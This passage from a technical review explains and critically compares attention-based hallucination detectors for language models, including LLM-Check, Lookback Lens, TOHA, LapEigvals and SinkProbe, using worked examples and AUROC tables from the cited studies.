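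Sriramanan and colleagues found that even 5 to 50 pairs of labelled answers were enough to show roughly which layers worked. For 32-layer models of about 7 billion parameters, layers 19 to 23 were close to the best on FAVA. This range did not carry over well to other data. On the GPT-3 biographies, early layers could be the best. Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025) tested the score with Llama-3.1-8B, which also has 32 layers, in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*. The first layer was the best on three of six data sets, which a user without labels could not have known.

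### Later tests of the untrained score

Unlike the original experiments, the 2025 study by Binkowski and colleagues had three models write their own short answers to questions, used another model to judge whether the answers were correct, and combined all layers in the score. With ordinary random sampling, AUROC was 0.49–0.59 across the models and data sets. Using only the best layer raised the range to 0.53–0.68, so combining the layers accounts for only part of the weak performance.

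In their 2026 study, the same score did considerably better. Its AUROC was between 0.64 and 0.77 across four models and seven data sets, two of which contained math problems. The improvement also appears on the data sets that both studies used, so the new ones do not explain it. The table compares results for Llama-3.1-8B on these five shared data sets. In both studies the model wrote its answers at a temperature of 0.1, at which it nearly always picks the most likely token. The last two columns show results for a probe trained on the same self-attention values, kept separate for each head.

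| Data set | Untrained, 2025 | Untrained, 2026 | Probe, 2025 | Probe, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| NQ-Open | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| SQuAD v2 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| TriviaQA | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.77 |

The probes performed almost equally well in both studies, except on the small TruthfulQA set. This suggests that the self-attention values were about equally informative and that the two studies combined them into the untrained score differently. The difference may be the division by the number of tokens, which the 2026 paper includes in its formula, while the 2025 paper describes only summing log-determinants over heads. However, the prompts and the judging model also changed, so the cause remains uncertain.

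The lowest result comes from the audit of reasoning models by Lu and colleagues. They asked DeepSeek-R1, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, about the technical documents that define internet protocols. Some questions asked for simple facts, such as a document's publication date, and others contained three false premises. The reader was a smaller model, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. The attention score had an AUROC of 0.46, with a reported uncertainty of 0.07. Reversing the score would raise this only to 0.54, so the disagreement about polarity matters little here.

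The length of the reasoning is a plausible cause of this failure. The chains averaged more than 1,000 tokens, and even in the hallucinated cases only about 13% to 18% of their claims were false, so an average over every token mostly reflects the true claims. Lu and colleagues also scored the text with a model that had not written it, and the audit can't separate the effect of that choice from the effect of length.

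LLM-Check's scores that don't use attention were also weak, with the hidden score reaching only 0.50 and the entropy score 0.53. Methods that sample several answers did better. SelfCheckGPT reached 0.71, and semantic entropy, which measures how much the meanings of the sampled answers vary, reached 0.85. But semantic entropy took days to run, while the LLM-Check scores took minutes.

### What a probe recovers from the same values

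The 2025 study used the same measurements but gave the heads' values separately to a logistic regression, which raised AUROC from 0.51 to 0.83 for Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA.

Adding the heads' scores loses information if hallucination raises self-attention in some heads and lowers it in others. Suppose one head scores −2 on correct answers and −3 on hallucinated ones, while another scores −4 on correct answers and −3 on hallucinated ones. The sum is −6 in both cases. A probe that subtracts the second head's score from the first's gets 2 for correct answers and 0 for hallucinated ones, which separates them perfectly.

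There is some evidence that this happens. In the 2025 study, Binkowski and colleagues tested each head of Llama-3.1-8B separately on TriviaQA, and self-attention differed significantly between hallucinated and correct answers in 80% of the heads. Yet the combined score was close to guessing. Opposite shifts that cancel out would explain both findings, although the test does not show the direction of each difference. Many of the differences may also be tiny, because with nearly 8,000 questions, even a head with an AUROC of about 0.51 can pass a significance test.

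Sriramanan and colleagues had also tried logistic regression and found no appreciable gain over the attention score alone. But they combined LLM-Check's scores, which were already averaged over heads, so their classifier could not use differences between heads. They also had only a few hundred FAVA answers.

A probe needs labelled answers, which LLM-Check was designed to work without, and the probe's weights may suit only one kind of question. In the 2025 study, a probe trained on the self-attention values from TriviaQA had an AUROC of 0.84 on held-out TriviaQA answers and 0.79 on NQ-Open, another set of short factual questions. Its AUROC fell to 0.57 on CoQA, which consists of conversations about supplied passages.

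## Lookback Lens, TOHA and attention to the source text

LLM-Check's attention score uses only each token's attention to itself, but other detectors measure attention to the source text. They are based on the assumption that an unfaithful answer draws on its source less than a faithful one does, or in an unusual way.

### A precedent in machine translation

The idea comes from machine translation. A typical translation model has an encoder, which reads the source sentence, and a decoder, which writes the translation. Cross-attention links the two. Its matrix has one row for each token of the translation and one column for each token of the source, and every row sums to 1. The total attention to the source is therefore the same even when the translation has nothing to do with it, and only the distribution of that attention over the source tokens can reveal the problem.

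*Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation* (Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues, 2022) averages the cross-attention of the decoder's last layer over all heads and rows. This gives the share of the translation's attention that each source token receives. The paper then uses optimal transport, which measures the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, to compare these shares with a reference pattern.

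One of their detectors compares the model's attention over the source tokens with an equal spread. If four source tokens receive shares of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, then 0.6 of the attention has to move to make the shares equal, so the score is 0.6. A high score means attention is concentrated on a few fixed tokens. In hallucinated translations, these are often irrelevant tokens such as punctuation or the end-of-sentence marker.

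The other detector measures a translation's distance from up to 1,000 good translations by the same model, all within 10% of its length, and averages the four smallest distances. Matching on length prevents the detector from flagging a translation just because it is long or short. A combined detector uses the distance from equal attention when that distance is extreme, and the distance from good translations otherwise.

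Guerreiro and colleagues tested these detectors on 3,415 German-to-English translations that the model itself had produced, in which people had marked the hallucinations. The table gives AUROC for all hallucinations together and for each of three kinds. LaBSE is a separate model that compares the meaning of the source with that of the translation.

| Detector | All | Fully detached from source | Strongly detached | Repeated phrases |
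|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from equal attention | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Distance from good translations | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Combined | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| LaBSE | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

Concentrated attention is an excellent sign of the most severe failures, where the translation is unrelated to the source, but a mediocre sign of less severe ones. Even the combined detector wrongly flagged 48% of the translations that were not hallucinations at the threshold that caught 90% of the hallucinations.

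### The lookback ratio

Chat models have no separate encoder. The source text and the answer share the same rows of attention, so a head that attends more to the answer has to attend less to the prompt. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, measure this balance for each head and each answer token:

source average = (attention to all prompt tokens) / (number of prompt tokens)

answer average = (attention to the answer so far) / (number of answer tokens so far)

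lookback ratio = source average / (source average + answer average)

A high ratio means that the head attends to the prompt, and the original hypothesis links a low ratio to hallucination. Some later papers keep this form, including *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025), but Binkowski and colleagues print the formula in their 2026 paper with the answer average in the numerator, which reverses the ratio's meaning. A probe can adjust by flipping the signs of its weights, but anyone setting a threshold by hand would need to know which form was used.

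The ratio for an answer token comes from the attention row of the token before it, as *LEMON* (2026) points out, so it describes the step at which the model chose the answer token.

Suppose that tokens 1 and 2 of the four-token example matrices are the source text, and tokens 3 and 4 are the start of an answer. The last row then gives these ratios for the choice of the next answer token:

| Matrix | Source average | Answer average | Lookback ratio |
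|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| First-token | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| Window | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The first-token matrix looks very well grounded by this measure, even though almost all of its attention to the source goes to token 1. Token 2 receives only 0.05, a fifth of what it gets in the uniform matrix. If token 1 is just a marker that starts every text, the head attends to almost none of the source's content. Binkowski and colleagues likewise object that an attention sink in the prompt does not ensure that the model uses the full context. In the model they examined, the strongest sink was almost always in the prompt.

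*AggTruth* (2025) points out that the lookback ratio treats the whole prompt as the source, including the system's instructions and the user's question, so a change in the instructions could change the score.

The ratio also depends on length. Dividing by the number of tokens keeps it at 0.5 for a head with uniform attention, however long the texts are, but the ratio of other heads can still vary with length. Suppose a head always gives half of its attention to a source of 1,000 tokens and half to the answer. Its ratio is about 0.01 after 10 answer tokens and about 0.09 after 100.

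### Training and testing the probe

Lookback Lens is a logistic regression trained on these ratios. Llama-2-7B-Chat has 1,024 attention heads, so each answer token has 1,024 ratios. Chuang and colleagues average each head's ratios over a passage of the answer, and the regression uses these averages to predict whether the passage is hallucinated.

The training answers came from Llama-2-7B-Chat. It summarised 1,000 CNN/DM news articles and answered 2,655 questions from Natural Questions, each with three documents of which only the middle one contained the answer. GPT-4o then judged every response and marked the unsupported phrases. It found 49.6% of the summaries and 67.8% of the answers correct. Human reviewers agreed with its verdict on 97% of 70 summaries and 94% of 50 answers. They checked the verdict on the whole response, not the exact boundaries of the marked phrases.

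Chuang and colleagues chose not to use HaluEval because its true and false answers come from different writers. They also argued that attention weights are more meaningful when the model generates the text itself than when it processes someone else's text under teacher forcing.

Lookback Lens tests its probe in two ways. With marked passages, the boundaries of each hallucinated phrase are known in advance, and the probe only has to classify it. With sliding windows, the probe scores every run of eight tokens, and a window counts as hallucinated if it overlaps a marked phrase. The table compares this probe, which uses lookback ratios, with one that uses the internal vectors of the model's 28th layer. It gives AUROC for both on the training task and on the other task.

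| Input | Trained on | Marked, same task | Marked, other task | Windows, same task | Windows, other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback ratios | Questions | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Lookback ratios | Summaries | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Internal vectors | Questions | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.58 |
| Internal vectors | Summaries | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.59 |

The two kinds of input work about equally well on marked passages. A new answer has no marked passages, so the closest test of monitoring one is the transfer of the window probes to another task. The lookback ratios did better there, but their score of 0.66 is still weak.

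The marked passages may be easier to classify for reasons unrelated to attention. GPT-4o was told to mark exact phrases or names, which tend to be short, while the supported passages are entire correct responses or everything before the first and after the last marked phrase. The average ratio varies less over a long passage than over three tokens, and the ratio also changes with position in the answer, so a probe could use length and position to tell the two kinds of passage apart.

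The window results on the same task are probably too high as well. Windows that start one token apart share seven of their eight tokens, so if windows from the same answer were in both the training and the test data, the probe was tested on near copies of its training examples. A further experiment supports this suspicion. Chuang and colleagues trained a probe for the larger Llama-2-13B-Chat on a separate set of Natural Questions and tested it on the original set. AUROC was 0.93 on marked passages but only 0.64 on windows. The new training questions came with one document instead of three, but this can hardly explain the low window result, since the probe did well on marked passages.

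### Heads that point the other way

The probe gives some heads positive weights, so that a higher lookback ratio counts as a sign of a supported answer, and gives others negative weights. This suggests that the original hypothesis does not hold for every head.

Chuang and colleagues trained new probes on selected heads to test whether heads with positive and negative weights both matter. For probes trained on questions and tested on summaries, the AUROC on marked passages was 0.85 with all heads and 0.83 with the 100 heads with the largest weights, positive or negative. It was 0.75 with only the 100 most positive heads and 0.74 with only the 100 most negative. Chuang and colleagues conjecture that the negative heads keep an answer consistent with itself, which would require attending to what the model has already written.

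The signs of the weights are weaker evidence than they appear, because when two heads behave similarly, a regression can give one a negative weight to correct for the other, even if both attend more to the prompt in supported answers. Still, given the results, a plain average of the ratio over all heads would probably not work as well as the probe.

### Reading with a larger model

A probe trained on the smaller model cannot be applied directly to Llama-2-13B-Chat, because the smaller model has 1,024 heads and Llama-2-13B-Chat has 1,600. Chuang and colleagues had both models process the same answers, then fitted a linear regression, which requires no labels, to predict the smaller model's ratios from the larger model's. The original probe can then score the predicted ratios.

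On marked passages, the transferred probe had an AUROC of 0.74 when trained on questions and tested on summaries, and 0.78 when trained on summaries and tested on questions. Probes trained directly on the larger model's ratios reached 0.84 in both cases.

The larger model read answers that the smaller model had written, which is the kind of forced scoring that Chuang and colleagues had argued against. Yet its probes transferred between tasks about as well as the smaller model's, which had reached 0.85 and 0.82. The ratio therefore doesn't seem to require attention from the model that wrote the answer, at least when the two models are closely related. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) also used Qwen3-14B to read answers written by several open models, and reports an AUROC of 0.84 for Lookback Lens.

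### Steering the answer while the model writes

Chuang and colleagues also used the probe to choose between continuations. The probe cannot rank single tokens, because all candidates for the next token share the same attention row. Instead, the model samples eight continuations of eight tokens each, and the probe scores them. The highest-scoring one becomes part of the answer, and this repeats until the answer is complete.

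Lookback Lens trained its probe only on the CNN/DM summaries and applied it to 1,000 news articles from XSum. GPT-4o judged 49.0% of the ordinary summaries and 58.6% of the steered ones to be correct, so the number of hallucinated summaries fell from 510 to 414. Steering also raised accuracy on Natural Questions from 71.2% to 74.2%.

Sampling several continuations does not explain the gain on XSum, because probes on internal vectors chose from continuations sampled in the same way and reached only 47.5% to 48.9%. A text-comparison model trained on about 731,000 examples matched Lookback Lens at 59.0%. However, GPT-4o both labelled the training data and judged the XSum summaries, so the probe may have learned some of GPT-4o's labelling patterns.

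The model wrote these summaries itself, so the experiment is better evidence of practical value than the AUROC on marked passages. But the method can only choose among the continuations it is given, and sampling eight of them at every step takes time. *COMPASS* (2025) describes an alternative that adjusts the attention of individual heads as the model writes, using a running estimate of how much the model relies on the source.

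### TOHA's spanning tree

*Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* (Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same intuition but looks for a strong path from each answer token back to the prompt. Its method, TOHA, treats the tokens as points in a network. The distance between two tokens is 1 minus the attention from the later token to the earlier one, so strong attention means a short distance. TOHA sets the distances between prompt tokens to zero, so they all count as a single point.

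TOHA then connects every answer token to the prompt, either directly or through other answer tokens, using the smallest possible total distance. The result is called a minimum spanning tree. The score is this total distance divided by the number of answer tokens. It lies between 0 and 1, and a high value indicates hallucination.

In the window matrix, tokens 1 and 2 are again the prompt. Token 3 gives 0.5 of its attention to token 2, so its distance to the prompt is 0.5. Token 4 gives no attention to either prompt token, so its direct distance to the prompt is 1, but it gives 0.5 to token 3. The shortest tree therefore connects token 4 to token 3 and token 3 to the prompt. Its total length is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and the score is 1/2 = 0.5.

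The same calculation gives about 0.13 for the first-token matrix and 0.71 for the uniform matrix. By both TOHA and the lookback ratio, the first-token matrix is well grounded, but the two methods differ on which matrix is least grounded. The lookback ratio is lowest for the window matrix, whose last row puts no attention on the source, while TOHA's score is worst for the uniform matrix, which spreads its attention evenly.

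The disagreement arises because TOHA measures connections individually instead of adding them up. If an answer token divides all of its attention equally among 100 source tokens, its shortest distance to the prompt is still 0.99. TOHA therefore treats diffuse attention as a sign of hallucination even when all of it goes to the source. The translation detector based on equal attention does the opposite, flagging attention that is too concentrated.

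The name "topological divergence" comes from topology, the branch of mathematics that studies how shapes are connected. Bazarova and colleagues define their score in topological terms and prove that it equals the length of the tree. In *HalluZig*, Samaga, Gonzalez Arroyo and Dey (2026) use a related tool to follow how connections change through a sequence of attention matrices.

When Bazarova and colleagues kept the distances within the prompt instead of setting them to zero, and measured a tree over the whole text, AUROC on conversational questions fell from about 0.9 to between 0.60 and 0.75. On another data set it fell below 0.4, so the polarity was reversed. A tree over the whole text also depends on the structure of the prompt, which is the same whether the answer is right or wrong.

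### Choosing the heads

TOHA needs labelled answers to decide which heads to use, although Bazarova and colleagues call it training-free. For every head, it computes the average score of the hallucinated answers minus the average score of the supported ones, and ranks the heads by this difference. It then tries the best head alone, the best two, and so on up to ten, and keeps the number with the highest AUROC on the labelled answers. An answer's final score is the plain average of its scores from the chosen heads.

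The TOHA experiments used 100 labelled answers, and 50 gave nearly the same results, whereas Lookback Lens used one to two thousand examples. TOHA needs fewer because it chooses a few heads instead of learning a weight for each one. The drawback is that it only uses heads in which hallucination raises the score and ignores those in which hallucination lowers it.

Many of the selected heads are copying heads, also called induction heads. Such a head attends to what followed an earlier occurrence of the current text, which helps the model repeat it. If there is no earlier occurrence, the head tends to attend to the first token instead. Bazarova and colleagues found that tokens in hallucinated answers often attended strongly to the first token in the selected heads.

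This observation seems at odds with the score, because the first token belongs to the prompt, so attending to it shortens the distance and makes an answer look better grounded. A hallucinated answer can only get a higher score if this fallback attention is weaker than the attention a head gives a source token when there is something to copy. For example, if a head gives 0.9 of its attention to a matching source token when there is one, and 0.6 to the first token when there isn't, the distances would be 0.1 and 0.4. Leaving the first token out of the prompt when computing the distance would make the difference clearer.

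Identifying copying heads requires no hallucination labels. Bazarova and colleagues averaged the scores of the four strongest copying heads in each model. For Llama-2-7B, AUROC fell slightly, from 0.90 to 0.89 on conversational questions and from 0.65 to 0.62 on longer answers. For Mistral-7B, it fell more, from 0.89 to 0.77 and from 0.76 to 0.66.

### TOHA's results

Bazarova and colleagues tested TOHA on question answering and summarisation with a source text in the prompt. MS MARCO and CNN/DM are parts of RAGTruth. MS MARCO has longer answers and CNN/DM has news summaries, and people labelled both. For CoQA, SQuAD and XSum, the five models wrote their own answers and GPT-4o helped to label them. RAGTruth has no answers by the two newest models, so those cells in the table are empty.

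| Model | MS MARCO | CNN/DM | CoQA | SQuAD | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | – | – | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | – | – | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.69 |

LLM-Check's attention score ranged from 0.44 to 0.61 on the same answers. TOHA was about seven times as fast as SelfCheckGPT with one extra sample. But on summaries, TOHA had no clear advantage over simpler methods. The maximum entropy of the model's predictions, which requires no attention matrices, did as well as TOHA or better on CNN/DM for two of the three models.

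The high results on CoQA and SQuAD are partly due to how the answers were selected. An answer counted as supported only if it matched a reference answer exactly. It counted as hallucinated only if it shared few words with the reference answers, contained none of them in full, and was also classed as hallucinated by GPT-4o. All other answers were discarded, including correct ones that were worded differently from the references.

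This selection suits a detector built on copying heads. The supported answers from SQuAD are its reference answers, which are all phrases copied from the passage. TOHA may therefore partly be detecting quotation, which would also explain why it does worse on summaries, where a faithful sentence often uses new words. The supported answers are also short, while the hallucinated ones can have any length. Dividing the tree by the number of tokens may not fully correct for this difference.

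On the full RAGTruth dataset, TOHA reached 0.70 for Llama-2-7B and 0.80 for Llama-2-13B, well above its results on the two parts tested separately. The full dataset also includes the data-to-text task, which has a higher rate of hallucination, and this could favour a score that differs between tasks.

Bazarova and colleagues tested whether heads chosen for Mistral-7B on one data set transfer to another. On CNN/DM and XSum, the results did not differ significantly from those with heads chosen on the same data. However, TOHA's AUROC on these two sets was only 0.60 and 0.66 to begin with, which left little room for a drop, and five runs per setting cannot rule out a moderate one.

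Bazarova and colleagues also applied their head selection to the lookback ratio. TOHA did better in all four comparisons, scoring 0.90 against 0.76 for Llama-2-7B on CoQA, for example. This selection may put the ratio at a disadvantage, because Lookback Lens uses heads of both polarities. When Binkowski and colleagues instead gave both measures to full probes, the AUROCs differed by less than 0.03 for every combination of four models and seven data sets. Several of those data sets supply no source text, yet on one of them, TriviaQA, both probes reached 0.81 to 0.87. The probes must be using something other than attention to a source, so a high AUROC alone does not show that either method measures faithfulness.

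## LapEigvals, SinkProbe and the attention collected by a few tokens

Binkowski and colleagues (2026) propose that several attention-based detectors, including probes on the lookback ratio and on TOHA's distances, depend on the attention a few tokens receive from all the others. They developed the idea from their 2025 detector, LapEigvals, which they designed to find bottlenecks in the flow of information between tokens.

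### The attention matrix as a graph

In mathematics, a graph is a set of nodes joined by links, and each link can have a weight. LapEigvals treats every token as a node and every entry of the attention matrix as the weight of a link. A node's degree is the total weight of its links. Since each row of the matrix sums to 1, counting the attention that tokens pay would give every token the same degree. Binkowski and colleagues therefore count the attention that a token receives, averaged over the tokens that can attend to it:

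dⱼ = (Aⱼⱼ + Aⱼ₊₁,ⱼ + … + A_Tⱼ) / (T − j + 1)

This is Ogasa and Arase's column average without the multiplication by row number. The Laplacian of the graph is L = D − A, where D is the diagonal matrix of the degrees.

The eigenvalues of a graph's Laplacian describe the graph's shape. In an undirected graph, for example, a second-smallest eigenvalue close to zero means that the graph is almost split into two pieces, with a bottleneck between them. Binkowski and colleagues hypothesised that hallucinations come with bottlenecks of this kind.

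The causal mask changes what the eigenvalues measure. Like the attention matrix, this Laplacian has only zeros above its diagonal, so its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries:

λⱼ = dⱼ − Aⱼⱼ

Each eigenvalue is the average attention a token receives minus the attention it gives itself. The 2025 paper uses this fact to avoid a slow computation, but it also means that attention between different tokens affects the eigenvalues only through the column averages. Suppose token 3 gives shares of 0.4 and 0.2 to tokens 1 and 2, while token 4 gives them 0.2 and 0.4. Swapping these shares between the two rows changes how much tokens 3 and 4 each attend to tokens 1 and 2, but every eigenvalue stays the same. The eigenvalues therefore can't reveal a bottleneck in the usual sense.

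The table gives the average attention received and the eigenvalues for the three four-token matrices, in order from token 1 to token 4.

| Matrix | Average attention received | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.52, 0.36, 0.29, 0.25 | −0.48, −0.14, −0.04, 0 |
| First-token | 0.91, 0.07, 0.05, 0.05 | −0.09, −0.03, 0, 0 |
| Window | 0.38, 0.33, 0.50, 0.50 | −0.63, −0.17, 0, 0 |

In the uniform matrix, token 1 receives 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 = 2.08 from four rows, which averages 0.52. It pays all of its own attention to itself, so its eigenvalue is 0.52 − 1 = −0.48. The last token's eigenvalue is always zero, because the only attention it receives is its own. (The 2025 formula leaves exact zeros out of the average, which would give token 1 of the window matrix 0.75 instead of 0.38, but exact zeros are rare in practice.)

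### Training LapEigvals

For each head, LapEigvals sorts the eigenvalues and keeps the k largest. Sorting discards the token positions, so the probe receives, for example, the third-largest eigenvalue but not the token it belongs to. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so k = 100 produces 102,400 numbers per answer. Principal component analysis compresses these into 512 combinations that preserve as much of the variation as possible, and a logistic regression uses the combinations to predict whether the answer is hallucinated.

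Binkowski and colleagues generated answers live with Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-3.5, on six sets of questions. GPT-4o-mini compared each answer with reference answers and marked it correct, incorrect or a refusal. They discarded the refusals, trained on 80% of the remaining answers and tested on the other 20%. They tried five values of k between 5 and 100 and reported results for the best one, which may inflate the results slightly.

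The table compares LapEigvals with the log-determinant probe, which uses only each token's attention to itself. The models generated the answers by ordinary random sampling, at a temperature of 1.

| Data set | Llama-3.1-8B, self-attention | Llama-3.1-8B, LapEigvals | Llama-3.2-3B, self-attention | Llama-3.2-3B, LapEigvals | Phi-3.5, self-attention | Phi-3.5, LapEigvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
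| CoQA | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| HaluEval | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| NQ-Open | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| SQuAD v2 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| TriviaQA | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

LapEigvals is better in 17 of the 18 comparisons, by 0.035 on average. The gain is largest on CoQA.

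Some of the gain could come from using more numbers per head, since the log-determinant probe uses only one. A third probe addresses this by using the k largest eigenvalues of the attention matrix, which are the largest shares of attention that tokens give to themselves. LapEigvals beat this probe by 0.028 on average, so the attention that tokens receive seems to carry additional information.

The AUROC comparison is better evidence for the Laplacian than the significance test that Binkowski and colleagues also report. On TriviaQA, the Laplacian's eigenvalues differed significantly between hallucinated and correct answers in 91% of the heads of Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 80% for self-attention. But the test counted each head's ten largest eigenvalues as ten separate examples. This gave the Laplacian ten times as many observations from the same answers, which makes small differences look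 significant.

### How stable the results are

Most of the further experiments used TriviaQA. With only five eigenvalues per head, LapEigvals beat the probe that used 100 eigenvalues of the plain attention matrix. Using all layers also worked better than using the best single layer. For Llama-3.1-8B at a temperature of 0.1, the AUROC was 0.87 with all layers and 0.78 with the best single layer.

Results varied little across four prompts, with AUROC between 0.88 and 0.90 for LapEigvals and between 0.84 and 0.86 for the self-attention probe. Temperature mattered more: in samples with 1,000 hallucinated and 1,000 correct answers each, every probe improved as the temperature rose. One possible reason is that at high temperatures the model sometimes draws a token to which it assigned a low probability, and the resulting errors may be easier to detect than errors to which it assigned a high probability.

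A LapEigvals probe trained on TriviaQA scored 0.82 on NQ-Open, almost as high as the 0.83 of a probe trained on NQ-Open itself. The TriviaQA probe also scored 0.81 on HaluEval, 0.77 on SQuAD and 0.70 on CoQA, but only 0.52 on TruthfulQA. The self-attention probe had fallen to 0.57 on CoQA, so the Laplacian features transferred better to that dataset.

The probes also overfit most on TruthfulQA. For Llama-3.1-8B at a temperature of 0.1, the probe on plain attention eigenvalues had an AUROC of 0.98 on the training answers and 0.82 on the test answers. LapEigvals scored 0.90 in training and also 0.82 on the test answers. The benchmark has only 817 questions, so the test set contains at most about 160 answers, and small differences between methods mean little.

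It is also unclear how much of the signal comes from the answers. The main prompt contains five worked examples and asks for the briefest possible answer, so most of the attention rows are complete before the model starts to answer. The features include those rows, so some of the AUROC may reflect how hard the question was, as in van Dijk's experiment, where the prompt alone gave 0.77 for another model on TriviaQA.

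### Attention sinks and SinkProbe

Researchers who study attention sinks already had a name for the average attention that a token receives, the sink score. Softmax forces every row of the attention matrix to sum to 1, so a head with nothing useful to retrieve must still attend to some tokens. In trained models, this attention often goes to the start-of-text marker or to punctuation. The value vectors of such tokens tend to be short, so attending to them adds little to the head's output. Earlier work cited by Binkowski and colleagues suggests that this helps keep the model from mixing its tokens together too much.

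In these terms, each eigenvalue in LapEigvals is a token's sink score minus its attention to itself. SinkProbe, the 2026 detector, omits the subtraction and gives the k largest sink scores from each head to a logistic regression, without the compression step used in LapEigvals.

SinkProbe omits LapEigvals' subtraction of each token's attention to itself, which changes which tokens rank highest. The first token can attend only to itself, so its eigenvalue is never positive. A start marker with a sink score of 0.9 has an eigenvalue of −0.1, while a comma with a sink score of 0.3 and self-attention of 0.1 has an eigenvalue of 0.2. LapEigvals keeps only the k largest eigenvalues, so with a small k it can leave out the strongest sink. In SinkProbe, the highest-ranked token is almost always in the prompt and is typically the start marker.

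Sink scores are less reliable near the end of a text, where each average covers only a few rows. The last token's sink score is its attention to itself. In the window matrix, tokens 3 and 4 have the highest sink scores, although no token in that matrix is a sink. Binkowski and colleagues found that the top sinks ranked third or lower increasingly lie in the answer, especially in solutions to math problems. They consider these lower-ranked sinks crucial for detection, but some of them may simply be the last tokens of the text.

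SinkProbe's features also depend more on text length than the 2026 paper suggests. In a head with uniform attention, the first token's sink score falls from 0.52 in a text of 4 tokens to 0.05 in a text of 100.

### SinkProbe's results

The 2026 experiments dropped CoQA and added the 12-billion-parameter model Mistral-Nemo and two sets of math problems. GSM8K contains grade-school problems, and UMWP was built around problems that have no answer. A program checked the models' GSM8K answers, and GPT-4.1 judged the others.

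Binkowski and colleagues discarded answers that were too long or that the judge could not verify. On HaluEval, this removed 2,468 of the 10,000 answers by Llama-3.1-8B but only 34 of those by Mistral-Nemo, so the two models' HaluEval results cover different sets of questions.

The table shows AUROC for Mistral-Nemo, averaged over five data splits, with the standard deviation across splits for SinkProbe. All five columns show results for probes trained in the same way.

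| Data set | Self-attention | LapEigvals | Lookback ratio | TOHA's distance | SinkProbe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.797 | 0.804 | 0.841 | 0.813 | 0.811 ± 0.036 |
| HaluEval | 0.797 | 0.831 | 0.837 | 0.837 | 0.849 ± 0.008 |
| NQ-Open | 0.750 | 0.765 | 0.782 | 0.776 | 0.787 ± 0.026 |
| SQuAD v2 | 0.749 | 0.777 | 0.783 | 0.770 | 0.790 ± 0.011 |
| TriviaQA | 0.810 | 0.860 | 0.866 | 0.865 | 0.878 ± 0.008 |
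| TruthfulQA | 0.798 | 0.806 | 0.804 | 0.811 | 0.821 ± 0.052 |
| UMWP | 0.847 | 0.847 | 0.866 | 0.841 | 0.876 ± 0.011 |

SinkProbe has an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.90 across all four models and is the best method in 23 of the 28 combinations of model and data set. Its average lead is about 0.03 over the self-attention probe, 0.02 over LapEigvals, and 0.01 over the lookback ratio and TOHA's distance.

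In at least 15 of SinkProbe's 23 wins, the lead over the next-best method is smaller than SinkProbe's own standard deviation. But the standard deviation overstates the uncertainty of the difference between two methods, because all methods used the same five splits and a hard split lowers every score. The number of wins suggests a real but very small advantage. SinkProbe's largest win and largest loss were both on UMWP. It won by 0.879 to 0.838 on Llama-3.1-8B and lost to the simple self-attention probe by 0.809 to 0.757 on Llama-3.2-3B.

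### Do the other detectors depend on sinks?

Binkowski and colleagues argue that sinks also explain why the older detectors work. An equation connects LapEigvals to sinks, but the connection is looser for the others. When tokens attend strongly to a sink, they have less attention left for themselves, which lowers LLM-Check's score, but attention to the nearest neighbours lowers it too, without any sink. In TOHA, many answer tokens have a short connection to a sink in the prompt, so the sink is likely to be part of the tree. The 2026 paper acknowledges that the lookback ratio and the sink score have no algebraic relation. They are linked only because each row of the attention matrix sums to 1.

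The similar AUROCs are consistent with a shared signal, but they do not show that the signal comes from the sinks. The probes could also share a dependence on question difficulty or answer length. A more direct test would be to remove the strongest sinks from the matrices, rescale each row to sum to 1, and measure how much each detector's AUROC falls.

### Which sink scores matter

To find out which sink scores the probe needs, Binkowski and colleagues trained it with a penalty that sets most of its weights to zero. They kept the ten largest sink scores of each head, giving 6,720 features for Llama-3.2-3B and 12,800 for Mistral-Nemo. The penalised probes used 1% to 4% of these features and performed about as well as those trained without the penalty. On GSM8K, 38 features were enough for Llama-3.2-3B. The middle and final layers contributed most.

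The 96% to 99% of features that the probe dropped may still be informative, because when several features carry the same information, this kind of penalty tends to keep one and drop the rest. A second method of measuring importance spread it over more features, although the two methods largely agreed on the top-ranked ones. The number of features kept probably also depends on the size of the data set. For Llama-3.2-3B, the probe kept 38 and 58 features on the two smallest data sets and more than 200 on the two larger ones, where there was more evidence to outweigh the penalty.

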